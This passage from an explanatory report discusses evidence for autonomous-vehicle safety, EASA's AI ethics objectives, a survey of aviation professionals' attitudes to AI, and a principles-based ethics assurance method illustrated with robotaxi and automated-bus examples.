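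| 20 reasons in a row that fit the scene | 1.5 |
| Approval by an authority that passes 95% of safe cars and 10% of unsafe ones | 9.5 |
| A complete record of 10 injury crashes in 10 million km | About 10 million |

A complete safety record is by far the best evidence. But if one unsafe company in 20 would hide enough crashes to make its record look safe, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 million to about 20. Cruise's incomplete crash reports show that this concern is realistic. An authority that checks the record can restore much of its value as evidence.

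The figure for approval depends on how often the authority passes unsafe cars. The public can hardly judge this if the test results are secret, as RDW's are for Tesla. Approval and publication therefore work best together.

People may not react to evidence in proportion to its strength. An explanation on a screen is vivid and easy to understand, while a crash rate is hard to interpret without comparing it with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. Neither Koo nor Kaufman compared the effect on the public of explanations, safety records and approvals, so their experiments cannot show which is most convincing.

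### EASA's eight ethics objectives

Ethics reviewers also consider privacy, fairness and the effects on people's work. In September 2026 EASA described this part of its framework as covering fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. Its detailed objectives are in Issue 2 and build on seven headings that a European Commission expert group proposed in 2019: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

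| Objective | What the applicant should do | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | Assess the system under the seven headings | The results of the other objectives |
| ET-02 | Prevent over-reliance, emotional attachment, addiction and manipulation | Tests of whether users can still oversee the system |
| ET-03 | Follow data protection law | A record or impact assessment |
| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias that could harm performance and safety | Error rates for each group of people |
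| ET-05 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and what data it records about them | Disclosure, for example in the manual |
| ET-06 | Assess and reduce harm to the environment and health | Figures on energy, emissions, noise and fuel |
| ET-07 | Identify the new skills that users need | A comparison of old and new tasks, and training |
| ET-08 | Prevent users from losing skills | Practice and regular tests |

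ET-05 needs only disclosure, and ET-03 needs mainly legal checks and documents. The environmental and training objectives need measurements and planning. None of these objectives requires anyone to explain how a network reaches its output.

A model explanation could be useful for ET-04. If a speech recogniser misunderstands 2% of radio calls from pilots with one accent and 8% from pilots with another, engineers can see the problem from the error rates. An explanation might then show whether certain vowels or background noise cause the errors, which would help engineers decide what training data to add. EASA suggests meeting ET-04 with policies, procedures or guidance that make developers aware of bias. Developers would not find the gap between 2% and 8% through awareness alone, although EASA also asks them, in its separate rules on data, to consider differences such as accents.

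ET-02 depends more on what the user is told during operation. EASA distinguishes acceptable reliance from over-reliance by whether the user can still oversee the system. A pilot can't oversee a system without information about its output and limits. But a persuasive explanation can make users less critical, so tests for this objective should include wrong outputs with convincing explanations.

EASA is now redistributing these objectives as it turns them into rules. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, privacy, bias, environmental effects and attachment stay in the ethics assessment. Over-reliance and skills move to human factors, and telling users that they are dealing with AI moves to explainability. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* also lists a requirement that Level 2 systems have no "socially unacceptable characteristics", but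 an explanation of the model cannot determine what society should accept.

If a system affects jobs, society at large or democracy, a European or national body, rather than EASA, would assess the applicant's answers. An aircraft system could therefore pass EASA's review before anyone had decided whether its effect on employment was acceptable.

### What 231 aviation professionals answered

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey in which EASA asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. The survey closed in January 2024 with 231 valid responses. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.58 for comfort, 4.28 for trust and 4.34 for acceptance, or 4.4 overall.

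Respondents were most positive about AI that assigns airlines to airport terminals, which averaged 4.88. They were least comfortable with AI taking over an air traffic controller's role, which averaged 3.62. They feared that controllers would lose their skills and be unable to take over if the system failed. Monitoring a pilot's physiological data to assess workload scored 4.18, partly because respondents worried about privacy and threats to their careers.

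Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one case, although EASA (2025) described this as about two thirds. Berlenga sorted 2,395 comments from people who rejected a case. Of these comments, 30% concerned the AI system itself, 28% its effects on people, 11% the use of data and 6% threats to aviation safety. Comments about the system itself included doubts about its performance and the conditions in which it would operate.

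The professionals expect the industry to make AI transparent and explainable, but explanations would address only some of their objections. For example, a pilot who objects to an employer collecting heart data needs limits on who may see and use the data, and a controller who fears losing skills needs regular practice.

EASA asked about regulation in six of the eight cases, and support for it ranged from 80.5% for terminal allocation to 98.3% for working in a team with AI. That case also had the second-highest average rating, at 4.71, so people wanted rules even where they were fairly comfortable with the technology. Between 52% and 77%, depending on the case, wanted EASA to oversee the system.

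These answers show that professionals want independent oversight, but not that an approval would increase their trust. The sample is also selective, because EASA recruited respondents through its AI community and digital channels. Of the respondents, 78% were senior professionals, and about three quarters worked directly with AI. These respondents may be more willing than passengers to name EASA as the right supervisor.

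On responsibility, 34% of the answers named the organisation that deploys the AI and 13% named the person using it. For accountability, the figures were 39% and 6%. These results support the view that a company should not shift blame to a pilot just because a screen displayed an explanation.

Professionals also have a claim to some of the benefits. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that companies should use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent and should compensate them for its commercial value. Even a perfect explanation of the resulting model would not determine what share the pilots should get.

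### Who benefits from a robotaxi, and who bears the risk

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the safety case to questions of this kind. The group, which includes the safety researcher John McDermid and Marten Kaas, bases its argument on four ethical principles:

- **Beneficence:** the people affected should benefit from the system.
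- **Non-maleficence:** the system should not cause unjustified harm.
- **Respect for human autonomy:** people should keep appropriate control over their own lives.
- **Justice:** benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should be shared fairly.

Transparency is the "+1" principle, as confidence is in the 4+1 principles of software safety. It provides the information that the other arguments need. Porter and colleagues distinguish assurance transparency, which concerns people's decisions throughout the system's life, from machine transparency, which concerns how the system works and what it produces. A safety justification is mainly a form of assurance transparency, and a model explanation is mainly a form of machine transparency.

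Their example is an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The developer lists everyone affected, with the benefits and risks for each group. A shortened version could look like this:

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience, lower fares | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy |
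| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the cars, poorer detection of people missing from the training data |
| Human taxi drivers | None without compensation | Loss of work |
| Workers who build and run the service | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial and legal losses, damage to reputation |

The developer also considers autonomy. For example, a woman travelling alone at night may not want the car to pick up a drunk stag party, even if sharing the ride is efficient. People should be able to give informed consent or opt out. Where that is impractical, as it is for most pedestrians, Porter and colleagues think trustworthy regulators may consent on their behalf.

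In the justice argument, the developer then considers how these effects combine. No group may bear risk without benefit, and a group that gets only a minimal benefit should receive more or be compensated. If the developer cannot fix such a problem, the working assumption is that the service should not go ahead. The developer also checks whether the service would make existing inequalities worse, for instance because disabled people cannot use it or poorer residents have to travel further to find affordable transport.

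Finally, experts and the people affected, or their representatives, look for a distribution that everyone can endorse. They use a method called reflective equilibrium, moving back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts, and adjusting the plan as they go. They might agree that the city must publish air quality data and reconsider the service if the air gets worse, and that taxi drivers must be offered retraining.

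This method's main advantage is that it separates groups that an overall safety figure combines. Suppose human-driven taxis seriously injure ten people a year, six passengers or drivers and four pedestrians. Robotaxis would injure seven, one occupant and six pedestrians. The total falls by 30%, so the service could meet a standard based on overall risk, but injuries to pedestrians rise by half. An ethics review would have to ask why pedestrians should accept that, and what could be changed.

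The method is harder to apply than a test of braking distance. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure harms such as anxiety and loss of privacy, and how much of each is tolerable. They also warn that powerful parties could dominate the negotiations.

### A bus with standing passengers

Suppose somebody can fully explain why a vehicle's action was safe. Whether this settles the ethical question depends on whose safety the explanation covers.

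An automated bus with standing passengers has to brake gently. Suppose it is travelling at 30 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 6 m/s² would stop in 5.8 metres, but the bus, braking at 2.5 m/s², would need 13.9 metres and would hit the pedestrian at about 16 km/h. The log would correctly record that the bus braked gently to protect its passengers.

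The explanation is true, but it leaves open whether a pedestrian should bear this risk for the sake of the passengers, and how many bruised passengers would justify one injured pedestrian. Answering those questions requires judging how much risk is acceptable and how people should share it.

However, the explanation does reveal a choice that a reviewer can examine. The operator could allow only seated passengers and brake harder, but the bus would carry fewer people. Or it could limit the speed to 25 km/h, at which the bus would stop in 9.6 metres even with gentle braking, but every trip would take longer. Uber's one-second braking delay was a similar trade-off, and an outside reviewer with only a description of the rule could have questioned it before the crash in Tempe.

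### Could a pedestrian reasonably object?

Porter and colleagues' definition of ethical acceptability suggests a good argument for giving explanations a larger role. They consider a system acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. Whether an objection is reasonable depends on the reasons for the decision. On this view, giving those reasons is part of justifying the risk, and a good enough explanation can settle whether the system is acceptable.

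Suppose the operator shows that a slower bus would lead many passengers to drive instead, and that their cars would injure more pedestrians than the bus does. A pedestrian who wants the slower bus would then be asking for a more dangerous street. If there is no better alternative, the objection is much weaker, and the explanation has answered the ethical question, at least for anyone who agrees that the aim should be fewer injuries to pedestrians.

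The argument works best when the alternative would be worse for the person objecting. If the slower bus would only delay each passenger by two minutes, someone still has to weigh that delay against another person's injuries. The successful explanation also covers much more than why the bus braked as it did. To give it, the operator needs figures on how people would travel and who would get hurt, but hardly any information about the bus's neural network.
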